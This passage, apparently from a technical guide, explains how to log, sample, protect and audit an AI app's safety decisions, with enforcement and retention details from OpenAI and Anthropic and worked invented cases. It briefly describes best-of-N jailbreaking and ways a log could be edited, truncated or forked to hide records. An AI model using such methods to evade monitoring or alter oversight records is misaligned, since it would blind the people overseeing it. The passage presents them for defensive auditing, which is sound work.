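Few developers publish the figures needed for this arithmetic on a real detector. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a model card, a document describing a model's training, tests and limits, for a classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) called the release rare in a field where platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers.

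Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026) reported that, in a test on images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find about the same amount of abuse. Flagged images were twice as likely to contain abuse. This mostly follows from the first result, since finding the same amount of abuse with 52% as many flags nearly doubles the precision. Neither result gives the precision itself, which might have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

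Infobae also reported more direct figures from two early users of the classifier. At fal, which runs image models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence alerts as new abuse material. The other 28% weren't necessarily harmless, since some may have been images already known to the authorities. SafetyKit, another partner, said it had detected 90% of the drawings and animations that sexualise minors. The fal figure is precision at high scores, while SafetyKit's is recall for one kind of material, so the two figures don't give both rates for any one task.

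### Finding what the detectors missed

A team can measure precision by reviewing its flags, but not recall, because the harmful items that the detectors missed all have the outcome "allowed". The invented app's detectors missed 100 harmful items, and its team would have to look at allowed items to learn that recall was 90%.

Allowed decisions therefore need records too, but these can be short. The invented app keeps the identifiers, time, surface, versions, scores and reason code, and stores the text only for items it has sampled. These records also help when someone asks why a system did nothing, as the Raine family is asking OpenAI.

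A uniform sample, in which every allowed item has the same chance of selection, would catch very few missed items. If reviewers read 2,000 of the 994,105 allowed items each day, they can expect to find 0.2 of the 100 missed items. They would find none on about four days in five, and would read about 10,000 harmless items for each harmful one.

However, missed items probably aren't spread evenly, because many will have scores just below a threshold. The invented app's team treats an allowed item as near-threshold if any of its scores is at least four-fifths of the threshold for that category. Suppose that 10,000 items a day meet this test and that they include 80 of the 100 missed items. If reviewers read 1,000 near-threshold items and 1,000 of the remaining 984,105, they can expect to find about 8 missed items, roughly forty times as many as if they read 2,000 allowed items chosen at random.

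The team can't simply scale up that result. Eight finds in 2,000 is 0.4%, and 0.4% of all allowed items would be almost 4,000 missed items, when the real number is 100. The reviewers found so many because they looked where harmful items were common. To correct for this, the team divides each find by the probability that the app would select that item:

**estimated total = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)**

Here yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer judges sampled item i harmful and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that the app selected it. The sum covers every item in the sample. Near the threshold, the app selected 1 item in 10, so each harmful item found there represents ten, and 8 of them give an estimate of 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80. This formula is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

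The formula works only if the team knows πᵢ, the probability that item i was selected. The invented app selects items when it makes each decision, because it has to keep their text, and writes the selection probability into the decision record. If someone later raises the rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, finds from items selected at the old rate still count for ten each, and those selected at the new rate count for five.

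Chance alone would move the near-threshold estimate of 80 by about 27 in either direction on a typical day, so anything from 30 to 130 would be unsurprising. The estimate for the other 984,105 items is much less reliable. The app selects about 1 in 984 of them, so the estimate is 0 on a day with no finds and 984 on a day with one. The average over many days would be close to the true figure of 20, but no single day's estimate could be. The team should report the two groups separately.

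Finding nothing in the larger group on a single day is weak evidence that nothing is there. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding nothing in 1,000 items is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, or nearly 3,000 missed items that day. Recall could then be as low as 23%, compared with 92% based on the near-threshold estimate alone. After thirty such days in a row, the upper limit falls to about 100 missed items a day, provided the detectors and the patients haven't changed.

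The second sample is worth keeping even though it finds almost nothing, because some harmful content scores far too low to appear in a near-threshold sample. The Raine family alleges that Adam's last image received such a score. A near-threshold sample would also miss the patient's message if she had typed it on the general chat screen, where the threshold is much higher. User reports can reveal some of these items too, and OpenAI advises developers to offer an easy reporting channel and have a person monitor it.

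Reviewers' mistakes matter more in the second sample than in the first. If reviewers wrongly judge 0.5% of harmless items to be harmful, reviewing 1,000 items will produce five false positives, which will add almost 5,000 to the formula's estimate of missed harmful items. A second person should confirm every item judged harmful in that sample before anyone reports a total.

### How OpenAI escalates against API users

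The precision a response requires depends on how much it harms someone who did nothing wrong and whether anyone can undo it. OpenAI's measures against people who use its models through other companies' apps range from a short wait to a permanent block.

Delayed streaming is the mildest of these measures. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI may hold back the reply while it runs further checks. If the reply passes, it starts late, so a harmless user who was wrongly flagged only has a short wait. If it fails, the request stops before any text appears, so half of a dangerous answer isn't left on the screen. In the invented app's records, a delayed reply would be hard to tell from one that was slow for another reason, so engineers investigating slow replies should consider this cause.

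OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels, the organisation receives an error and a warning email. If these requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the whole organisation's access to the model. In the invented app, everyone could then lose the assistant because of a few patients' requests.

Safety identifiers let OpenAI act against one user instead, but this is harsher for that person. After what OpenAI calls a high-confidence violation, it blocks the identifier from its models completely, and every later GPT-5 request under that identifier returns an error. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. It says it may currently restrict or block identifiers over risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

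Even high-confidence decisions can be wrong. If OpenAI's decisions were as precise as the invented app's flags above 0.9, one blocked user in four would be innocent and have no way to regain access. Someone else may have written the message, such as a husband using his wife's account. The app could give a wrongly blocked patient a new identifier, but OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and the two would look the same from outside the app. OpenAI lets developers route warnings and deactivation notices for an identifier to their own support staff. The invented app's team should do this, since a warning may be its only chance to step in before a block.

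OpenAI's rules for its cybersecurity models are easier to defend. *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that the company is still calibrating its systems and that they may sometimes flag legitimate security research. If the developer supplies a safety identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user's access, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. The penalty is temporary, and those who think it is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

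Some customers have zero data retention, a contractual setting under which OpenAI doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering. For them, OpenAI also blocks individual requests. The error can arrive in the middle of a streamed reply, in which case the record has to show that only part of the reply was delivered.

### Warnings over child sexual abuse material

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced measures that include interventions in ChatGPT. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes these interventions as interrupting harmful behaviour and pointing people towards help. When ChatGPT identifies a request for child sexual abuse material, it stops the conversation and displays a warning. The warning explains that sexualising children causes harm even when the material is artificial, and directs the user to specialist support.

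Press reports differ on what happens to the user's account. Infobae and Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* both report a 24-hour pause. Business Today, citing OpenAI's Help Centre, reports that OpenAI may suspend the account "in some cases" and specifies no standard 24-hour period. The user receives an email giving the reason for the suspension and its length. Both versions could be right if 24 hours is the usual first suspension and OpenAI reserves the right to vary it. Either way, the log should record when each suspension actually started and ended, because nobody could reliably work out those times later from the published rule.

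Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, permanent closure and reports to the authorities. Business Today adds that closure follows a separate review. These steps look gentler than the rule in September 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it reported every instance, including requests, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US and immediately banned the accounts. Neither Infobae nor Kumari explains whether the new steps replace that rule or cover cases it missed.

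The new measures cover personal accounts in ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, on the web and on phones. They don't cover Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, voice mode, the desktop apps or the coding tool Codex. The same request can therefore lead to a warning on a phone but not in a desktop app, so an investigator who finds no warnings from the desktop apps can't conclude that nobody made such requests there. People who haven't signed in may also see the warning, but their repeat attempts are harder to connect without an account.

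There is little public evidence on whether the warnings work. According to Infobae, Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a test of deterrent messages, but the article gives no results. It also quotes Frances Frost of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse and advised OpenAI, as saying that its helpline already gets frequent calls from people referred by an AI chatbot. Some people evidently follow these referrals, but the calls don't show whether a warning makes them stop.

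Users can challenge a suspension through a link in the email. Business Today reports that neither appealing nor acknowledging the warning automatically restores access. If a one-day suspension ends before the appeal is decided, winning mainly clears the user's history, which matters because the next penalty may be heavier. The system therefore has to add the appeal's result to the account's record even after access has returned.

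Warnings, suspensions and closures can each have their own appeal. OpenAI tells users who have received more than one notification to use the link for the decision they want reviewed. When users appeal a warning or closure, it asks for details such as their user ID and an explanation of the account's activity. It doesn't list a reference number for the decision among those details, though the emailed link may include one.

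If a suspended user was signed in, ChatGPT hides the conversation from their history and they cannot reopen it. There are good reasons to hide it, but a user whose words the detector misclassified must then dispute a judgement about text they can no longer see. Whether their appeal gets a proper hearing depends on what OpenAI has kept.

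## Storing the records: completeness, protection, retention and access

Even a detailed record is useless if it has been lost by the time someone looks for it. If the example app's safety server loses power at 9:02, just after the patient sees the crisis line, the record of that decision may be lost unless the server saved it before showing the line.

### Decide, write, acknowledge, act

A safety decision goes through four steps. The policy produces an outcome (decide), the server adds the record to its log (write), the logging software confirms that it has the record (acknowledge), and the app shows the notice, delivers the reply or withholds it (act).

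When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before moving them to the disk. Data still in memory survive if only the program crashes, but a power failure erases them. To prevent this loss, the program has to tell the operating system to write the data to the disk and then wait until it finishes, which programmers call synchronising.

| Order of steps | What a badly timed crash leaves |
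|---|---|
| Act, then write | The patient saw the notice, and no record exists |
| Write without synchronising, then act | The same after a power failure, but a crash of the program alone does no harm |
| Write and synchronise, then act | A record exists, but nothing shows whether the app acted on it |

The last order is the safest for evidence, and any incomplete records it leaves are easy to recognise because the app server adds a separate delivery entry to each record. If that entry is missing, the investigator knows that the app made the decision but not whether the patient saw the result, since the server may have displayed the reply and crashed before confirming delivery.

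A system that acknowledges a decision before saving anything can't also guarantee that the evidence survives a crash. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no queue or cryptography removes this trade-off. The paper describes a rebuilt version of RuntimeGuard-AI, a program that evaluates a policy and records the result. An article on the first version had reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce, and Beshane treated the mismatch as a design failure.

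The new version returns a signed receipt for each decision, with the request identifier, a hash of the request, the record's sequence number and a field showing whether the record had reached the disk. In the fastest mode, that field reads `durable=false`. In the two synchronised modes, the program returns a receipt only after the operating system reports success. If the app never gets its receipt and asks again, the program returns the original decision without adding a second record to the log. The program rejects any request that reuses an identifier with different content.

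Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro, with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes.

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only, no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, not synchronised | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, contents synchronised | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Signed record, contents and file details synchronised | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

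Synchronising each record cut throughput by a factor of about 113. More threads didn't help, because they all waited for one lock that keeps the records in order. Throughput stayed near 243 records a second, while the median delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one thread to 32 with eight.

The invented app could work this way. It makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, or about 12 a second, which is 5% of the rate that machine handled. Requests would seldom queue, so the delay should be closer to 4 milliseconds than to 16, and a patient waiting for a language model wouldn't notice a delay of either length. A peak of twenty times the average would use nearly all of the machine's capacity. A larger service could run several writers, each with its own sequence, or let many records share one synchronisation, as databases commonly do. Beshane tested neither arrangement, and the benchmark covers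 only one machine running one simple text-matching policy, with no network in between.

### When the log is unavailable

If a write to the log fails, Beshane's program stops accepting decisions. Continuing would leave a gap in the sequence, which the program would later have to hide or reject. Stopping protects the evidence, but it could harm a patient who asks about an overdose while the log's disk is full.

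The invented app's team decides whether an action must wait for its log record by considering whether the action can be undone. If the assistant could order medicine from a pharmacy, the order would wait for a synchronised record, because nobody can undo a dose once the patient has taken it. When the main log is unavailable, the medication screen withholds the model's reply and shows a fixed page with the pharmacist's number and the crisis line. The general chat screen still delivers the reply, and the app saves the record to a reserve file on another disk. Blocks take effect immediately on every screen, since delaying them until the log is written would not protect anyone.

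If the system keeps running without the main log, someone could fill the disk on purpose to act unrecorded. The team therefore gets an alert at the first failed write, and the general chat screen switches to the fixed page after ten minutes.

### Finding records that nobody wrote

A restart is a good time to check the log for gaps. Beshane's program discards an incomplete record at the very end of the log, since a crash in the middle of a write leaves one there. It won't open the log if a complete record is damaged or a record number is missing. Reading, checking and sorting 100,000 records took about one second, and the time grew almost in proportion to the number of records, so a day's records from the invented app should take roughly ten seconds.

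Sequence numbers can't reveal a decision that never received one. *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for logging an AI system's refusals. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the internet's standards body has not adopted. The draft's completeness rule requires every logged attempt to have exactly one outcome: a denial, a generation or an error. An attempt without an outcome therefore points to a lost record. The "started" entries that the invented app writes before each check work the same way.

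The rule still depends on somebody logging the attempt, and *SCITT-Refusal-Events* acknowledges that the scheme alone can't detect a system that bypasses logging entirely. The invented app can detect some of these gaps because its model gateway keeps a separate log. If the gateway counts 500,000 replies in a day and the decision log covers only 499,200, then 800 replies went unchecked or unrecorded. The comparison works because different software writes the two logs, but it would miss a fault that stopped both.

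### A chain that exposes edits

Saving a record doesn't stop someone from changing it later. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by computing each record's hash from its own content and the hash before it:

**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)**

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ means "joined end to end", and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose an employee changes the second of three records from "flagged" to "allowed". The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

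| Record | Original outcome | Stored hash | Outcome after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allowed | 7ac1 | allowed | 7ac1 |
| 2 | flagged | e05b | allowed | 41d9 |
| 3 | warned | 93f2 | warned | c86e |

Anyone who recomputes the chain finds that the second hash no longer matches. If the employee replaces that hash, e05b, with 41d9, the mismatch moves to the third record, whose stored hash was computed from e05b. But if the employee also replaces the third hash, 93f2, with c86e, the whole chain is valid again. A chain stored in one place therefore protects against people who can only edit a record, but not against people who can rewrite the whole log.

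Deleting the newest records is even easier. If someone deletes the last of three records, the first two still form a valid chain with no gap in their sequence numbers. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge in *PerceptFence* that their own prototype, which filters what an AI assistant can see on a shared screen, has this problem. Its audit log check detects edited or reordered entries, but accepts a log that has lost its latest entries, and even an empty one. This is a serious weakness in an incident log, because the newest records are the ones someone would most want to remove after an incident.

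The operator can address this by giving the latest hash and the number of records to someone outside its control. If a hospital that uses the invented app holds "three records, ending in 93f2", it can detect a chain cut to two records or a rewritten chain of three. Records are protected only once the hospital receives a hash that covers them. If the app sends one every minute, someone could still remove up to a minute's records, or about 700 decisions, before the next one. Signed receipts help in a similar way, since anyone who holds one can demand to see the matching record.

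### Proving one record without showing the rest

A hash chain makes it awkward for an outsider to check a single record. To connect the patient's record to a hash the hospital holds, the auditor would need every record in between, most of them about other patients.

A Merkle tree lets the operator prove that one record belongs to the log without disclosing the others. The software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. For four records a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d))), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two hashes. To prove that c belongs to the tree, the operator supplies c, the hash of d, and the combined hash of a and b. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the root published earlier. For a tree with a million records, each proof needs only 20 such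 hashes.

Beshane's software groups records into batches and builds a tree for each batch. It then signs the tree's root together with the number of records and the hash of the previous batch's statement. Building and signing a batch of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one record's place in it took about 4 microseconds. This work happens after the app has acted, so patients don't wait for it.

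An operator could still keep two histories and show a different one to each auditor. Auditors would notice only if they compared roots or relied on an independent witness, which Beshane's prototype doesn't include. The prototype also doesn't protect against an administrator who replaces the program, keys and logs together.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already uses a signed log for a narrower purpose. *Access Transparency* describes a service that tells eligible business customers when Anthropic staff view their content. In a beta version, customers can check that an event is in the log and that entries have only been added since their last check. The proof does not cover one of the event's two workspace identifiers, so verifying an event gives a customer no cryptographic assurance of that identifier.

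### A valid chain can hold a false record

None of these methods shows that a record was true when the software wrote it. If the invented app recorded a score of 0 for a detector that had crashed, the chain would preserve that 0. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, separates checks on the log's operator from checks on whether its entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do only some of the checks and believe they have finished.

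RuntimeGuard-AI computes the policy's hash from the same text that it evaluates, so a caller can't attach one policy's label to another policy's results. But it doesn't verify the model identity, user identity or time that the caller supplies, and its signature doesn't prove that any model ran.

### How long Anthropic and OpenAI keep data

Companies keep data for different periods depending on what their detectors find. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers personal accounts. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their chat history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. If an automated system flags a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It may keep chats longer to comply with the law, resolve disputes or combat violations.

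For customers who build on its models, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a default retention period of 30 days from receipt or generation, with the same two- and seven-year periods for flagged material. The 30-day default doesn't apply if the customer uses a service with longer storage, the two sides have agreed to different terms, Anthropic needs the data to enforce its policy, or the law requires otherwise.

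"Up to" sets a maximum, so a flagged conversation may already have been deleted after twenty months. Anthropic may also hold a score for as long as five years without the text that produced it, which would give a user little to base an appeal on.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its developer services for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it is necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The Responses interface also stores response data for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, and the Conversations interface stores data until someone deletes it. The moderation endpoint keeps neither kind of data, so if the invented app's harm detector were OpenAI's, the scores on the patient's reply would be stored only in the app's own record.

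### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Even under zero data retention, Anthropic temporarily stores hashed representations of prompts if the customer turns on prompt caching, which reduces the processing of repeated text.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew the zero data retention setting for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The change affects organisations that had used this setting, since Anthropic already stored the data of personal accounts. After 30 days, Anthropic automatically deletes the data unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

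Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A check that processes requests one at a time and keeps no record of them can't detect this pattern. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figure for how much misuse it has caught this way.

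The rule has since gained an exception. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, whose latest additions date from 9 November 2026, lists six models and gives the retention period as "at least 30 days". Eligible customers can temporarily have zero data retention on the three Fable models for internal business applications. This is a stopgap until the system announced in September in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* is ready. Customers will then be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will look for patterns in the data, and alerts will go to the customer's staff, with no human review required at Anthropic.

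OpenAI chose a similar design. On 19 August 2026, it said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that it would continue to offer the setting, and previewed automated monitoring across related requests. OpenAI's staff would see an alert's category and severity but not the flagged content. Customers could share that content if they wanted to appeal.

OpenAI reserves the right, with written notice, to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the customer's retention setting.

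A developer who chooses zero data retention takes on more of the record-keeping. If the invented app's team used this setting and stored no text itself, a patient's complaint might contain the only copy of the exchange.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which must be technically able to record events throughout their lives. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes the logs must serve: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

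Under Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change that period. The EU has since amended the Act, so a team should check the current text before relying on the six-month minimum.

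The start dates for the logging rules have also changed. According to the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products under other EU safety laws.

Whether a content filter is high-risk depends on Article 6 of the Act and the two annexes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* gives biometric identification, education, migration management and recruitment as examples of high-risk uses. Software that filters job applications therefore falls under the Act's logging duties, but filtering abusive chat messages isn't enough to bring software under them. The invented app's team would need legal advice if its medication feature might count as a medical device.

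A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model is responsible for the finished system's compliance. If it must keep logs for six months but the model provider deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days, the company has to store the necessary logs itself.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a complete technical log of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors is insufficient where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or whether anyone exercised oversight. This is the paper's reading of the law, and regulators may require less.

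### Storing less about patients

The strongest objection to storing these records is that it collects people's most private questions in one place, where thieves can steal them, courts can demand them and curious employees can read them. A patient who knows this may not ask about taking a second tablet.

Most of the people in such a store would have done nothing wrong. The invented app's detectors flag 5,895 items a day, of which 4,995 are harmless. If the team copied Anthropic's two-year limit and always kept flagged text for the full period, it would hold about 4.3 million texts, roughly 3.6 million of them harmless. The team therefore ties deletion to the outcome and, for flagged items, to the reviewer's finding. These periods are invented:

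| Outcome | Life of the decision record | Life of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 6 months | Not stored, except for 30 days in the random and near-threshold samples |
| Warned | 1 year | 90 days, so that the patient can appeal |
| Flagged | 2 years | 7 days after a reviewer clears it, otherwise 1 year |
| Blocked | 1 year | 90 days, or until any appeal ends |

When an item fits two rows, such as one that the app blocks and also sends for review, the longer period applies. Storage costs hardly matter, since a million records a day, at about 2 kilobytes each, take up about 2 gigabytes.

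The decision records and the text need separate stores. This keeps scores and versions available after the text is deleted, and it keeps the hash chain intact. If the chain covered the text itself, deleting a conversation would make its link impossible to recompute. The invented app's chain covers only the decision record, which contains a keyed hash of the text, so the team can delete the text without breaking the chain. When whole records expire, the team keeps the last hash of the deleted records as the starting value for the rest.

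The hashes need a key because, as Beshane warns, a plain hash doesn't hide a field that has few possible values. Five thousand drug names in 200 common phrasings make only a million possible questions, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them in well under a second. Even with a key, an employee who can use the app's hashing service can submit guesses, so the team keeps the key in a separate system that limits requests. The team also changes the key every month and deletes each old key once the text from that month has expired. After that, nobody can use that month's hashes to check a guess or to confirm a patient's copy of a conversation.

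Redacted text keeps more of the meaning but lets some secrets through. Negi and Beshane tested their filter on 480 synthetic screens of the kind that software support staff see. It removed 889 of 968 secrets and personal details, or about 92%, compared with 58% for Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data. On types of screen held back for testing, the filter removed 97% of the secrets and personal details but kept only 76% of the words needed for the task. Patients' messages would probably be harder to filter. A filter that finds email addresses and passwords would leave "I take methadone" untouched, and if it removed the drug's name, an investigator could no longer judge the reply.

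### Who can open the text

The team can also limit who reads the remaining text. In the invented app, support staff see the outcome and reason code, engineers see scores without text or account identifiers, and incident reviewers can open the text only for cases assigned to them. This role-based access doesn't stop a reviewer from misusing a legitimate assignment, so the system also records who opens each text, when, and for which case. A second person checks a sample of these entries every week, because the log would deter little misuse if nobody read it.

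Anthropic takes a similar approach to data from its covered models. It states that by default none of its staff can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. Anthropic shares some of this information with eligible customers as events that give the time, department, reason code and message identifier, but not the employee's name. Customers who stored the identifier from the original response can use it to find which of their requests someone read.

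The events can take two business days to arrive, so they won't help stop an intrusion in progress. They leave out automated processing, and the service excludes personal accounts, the Claude apps for businesses and models that customers reach through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. An empty feed is therefore evidence only about human access on the covered services.

Deletion dates need an exception for investigations, since a complaint may still be open when the text it concerns is due for deletion. A hold suspends deletion for particular records. If holds are easy to set and nobody ends them, an organization can end up keeping everything. For customers with their own encryption keys, Anthropic records an event whenever it preserves content beyond the usual period, even if software initiated the preservation, and gives the reason as either a policy investigation or a child-safety report.

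Each hold in the invented app lists the individual decision identifiers it covers, who set it, the reason, and the date it ends unless someone renews it. When support staff open the patient's case about the crisis line, they place a 60-day hold on `dec_8f2c` and `dec_8f31`. A reviewer may clear the flagged reply the same afternoon. Without the hold, its text would be deleted a week later, perhaps before anyone had answered the patient.

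## Reconstructing a flagged event from its identifier

A hold keeps the records available, but someone still has to use them to reconstruct what happened. This took only two records for the complaint about the crisis line, but a second invented case takes more work.

On the evening of 12 October, a man opens the app's medication screen and asks if he can take his late wife's tramadol, a strong painkiller, for his back. The reply advises against using someone else's prescription and describes the side effects. A notice above it tells him to speak to a pharmacist first. He takes the tramadol anyway, along with his usual sleeping tablet, and spends two nights in hospital. On 14 October, his daughter complains that the app has a list of his medicines but never mentioned that the two drugs are dangerous together. She attaches a screenshot showing the notice's reference.

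### The order of work

1. Preserve the records. Place a hold on every identifier you know, and copy the current policies and detector settings before anyone changes them. If the model's provider deletes its own copies after 30 days, ask it the same day to keep them.
2. Open the decision record that the reference leads to, and read the delivery entry with it.
3. Collect the linked requests, responses and tool calls, including the allowed ones. Extend the hold to each new identifier.
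4. Put everything in order by time, and use the sequence numbers to look for missing records.
5. Retrieve the policy version given in each record, which may not be the current one. Find out whether anyone applied an emergency fix as well. In the mortgage case that Ojewale and colleagues describe, the bank also needs to know who authorised any such fix.
6. Check earlier decisions on the account, whatever their outcome. Include notices from the provider. OpenAI can send the developer a webhook (an automatic message from one server to another) when it issues a warning or a deactivation for a safety identifier.
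7. Add human actions, such as an earlier complaint or a reviewer's change to an outcome.
8. Separate what the records contain from what you infer from them.
9. State the gaps, and say which of them could change the conclusion.

The first step is to preserve the evidence, because routine work can destroy it. On 13 October, the day before the complaint, the invented app's team lowered one of the thresholds relevant to this case. The team did nothing wrong, but the settings from the evening of 12 October now exist only in the policy archive and the decision records.

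### The complaint with full records

The reference leads to `dec_a412`, the decision on the reply. Its request identifier leads to the rest.

| Recorded time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October, 21:14:02 | `dec_a410` | The app checks his message. The score for illicit activity is 0.41, the threshold is 0.50, and the outcome is "allowed". |
| 21:14:04 | `dec_a411` | The assistant proposes to fetch his medicine list. The app allows the tool call. |
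| 21:14:07 | Tool log | The request for the list times out. |
| 21:14:09 | App server | The server delivers the reply in full, with the notice. |
| 21:14:11 | `dec_a412` | The app checks the reply. The score for illicit activity is 0.72, the threshold is 0.60, and the outcome is "warned". |
| 14 October, 10:31 | Support log | Staff open a case for the daughter's complaint. |

According to these times, the notice appeared two seconds before the app decided to show it. The app server shows a notice only after a decision to show one, so its clock must be slow. The safety server's sequence numbers have no gaps that evening, so no decision record is missing.

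All three decisions were made under policy version 2026-09-22.1, which set the threshold for messages at 0.50, so the app followed the policy in force when it did not warn the man at a score of 0.41. The version of 13 October sets the threshold at 0.40, and an investigator who opened only that version would wrongly conclude that the app had broken its own rule.

The app didn't keep the text of his message, so the team types it out from the daughter's screenshot. The keyed hash of the typed text matches the one in `dec_a410`, so the detector scored this text. A mismatch would have proved little, because the team could have mistyped the message.

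The account's history shows that messages sent on 7, 9 and 11 October scored 0.42, 0.44 and 0.47 for illicit activity, which the daughter didn't know. The app allowed all three and kept none of the texts. Keeping none isn't suspicious, because the app samples one near-threshold message in ten and would miss all three about 73% of the time.

The records show that the app checked the message, that the request for the medicine list failed, and that the notice appeared with the reply. The investigator reasonably infers that the reply didn't mention the sleeping tablet because the model never received the list, but the model might have left it out even with the list. The team can test this inference on other conversations. If replies nearly always mention a dangerous combination when the list arrives, the failed request becomes the more likely cause. The records identify only the man's account,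 so it is also an inference that he wrote the message himself.

The delivery entry can't show whether he read the notice, and no record can show whether he would have taken the tramadol without asking the app. The three earlier messages might have been about the same tablets or something unrelated. Knowing which could change the conclusion, and his phone may still have the conversations, so the investigator should ask for them.

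### The same complaint with only the flags

If the app had stored a record only when a score reached its threshold, it would have kept the reply's record, with the score of 0.72 and the notice, but no decision records for the message, the tool call or the three earlier messages. If it had logged only events with the outcome "flagged", a search for the daughter's reference would have found nothing, because the outcomes that evening were all "allowed" or "warned".

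| Question | Full records | Only scores that reached a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Did the notice appear? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the app check his message? | Yes, with a score of 0.41 | It started a check, but the result is unknown |
| Were there earlier signs on the account? | Three near-threshold scores in the previous week | None that anyone can see |
| Did the model have his medicine list? | No, the request timed out | Unknown |
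| Did the app act at its first opportunity? | No | Apparently yes |

The investigator with the smaller log knows that a check on the message started, because the reply's record lists `dec_a410` as its parent. But they can't tell whether the check returned a low score or crashed. Sequence numbers don't help either, because the smaller log would omit about 994,000 of each day's million by design.

The full records change the conclusion in the last row. From the smaller log, the app seems to have met one risky item and immediately attached a notice to it, so the team might reword the notice and close the case. The full records show that the app had an earlier chance to act, when the medicine list failed to arrive and it let the model answer without it. The remedy is to add a rule for the medication screen so that when the list is unavailable, the app tells the patient and shows the pharmacist's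 number.

The near-threshold scores are much weaker evidence that the app should have acted sooner. In the invented app, only 80 of the 10,000 near-threshold items each day are harmful, and scores from one account aren't independent. A warning at 0.41 would have been right for this man but for almost no one else with that score.

### Running the detector again

While the case is open, somebody will probably suggest running the man's message through the detector again. If the detector has been updated since, the new score doesn't show what the original score was. Suppose its maker has released version 4.3.0, which gives the message 0.55. The team might then wrongly tell the daughter that the message was above the threshold of 0.50 all along, when the old version gave it 0.41 on 12 October and the policy was applied to that score.

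The team can use the test messages it scores every day to estimate how far the versions' scores differ. If scores for illicit activity on those messages rose by 0.12 on average when the new version arrived, the team should expect a message that used to score 0.43 to score roughly 0.55 now. That makes the recorded 0.41 plausible but doesn't confirm it, because an average change is weak evidence of how much any one message's score changed.

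Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators may need to simulate an incident again, with the same model version and runtime environment, to understand it. If the invented app's team runs its own detector, it can keep a copy of each version and its settings. If the old copy gives the same input a score of 0.41, that would be good evidence that the record is right. The input includes any context the detector received. If the detector had the previous three messages as context on the 12th, it may score the last message differently without them. If a provider runs the detector and updates it without changing its name, the old version may no longer be available.

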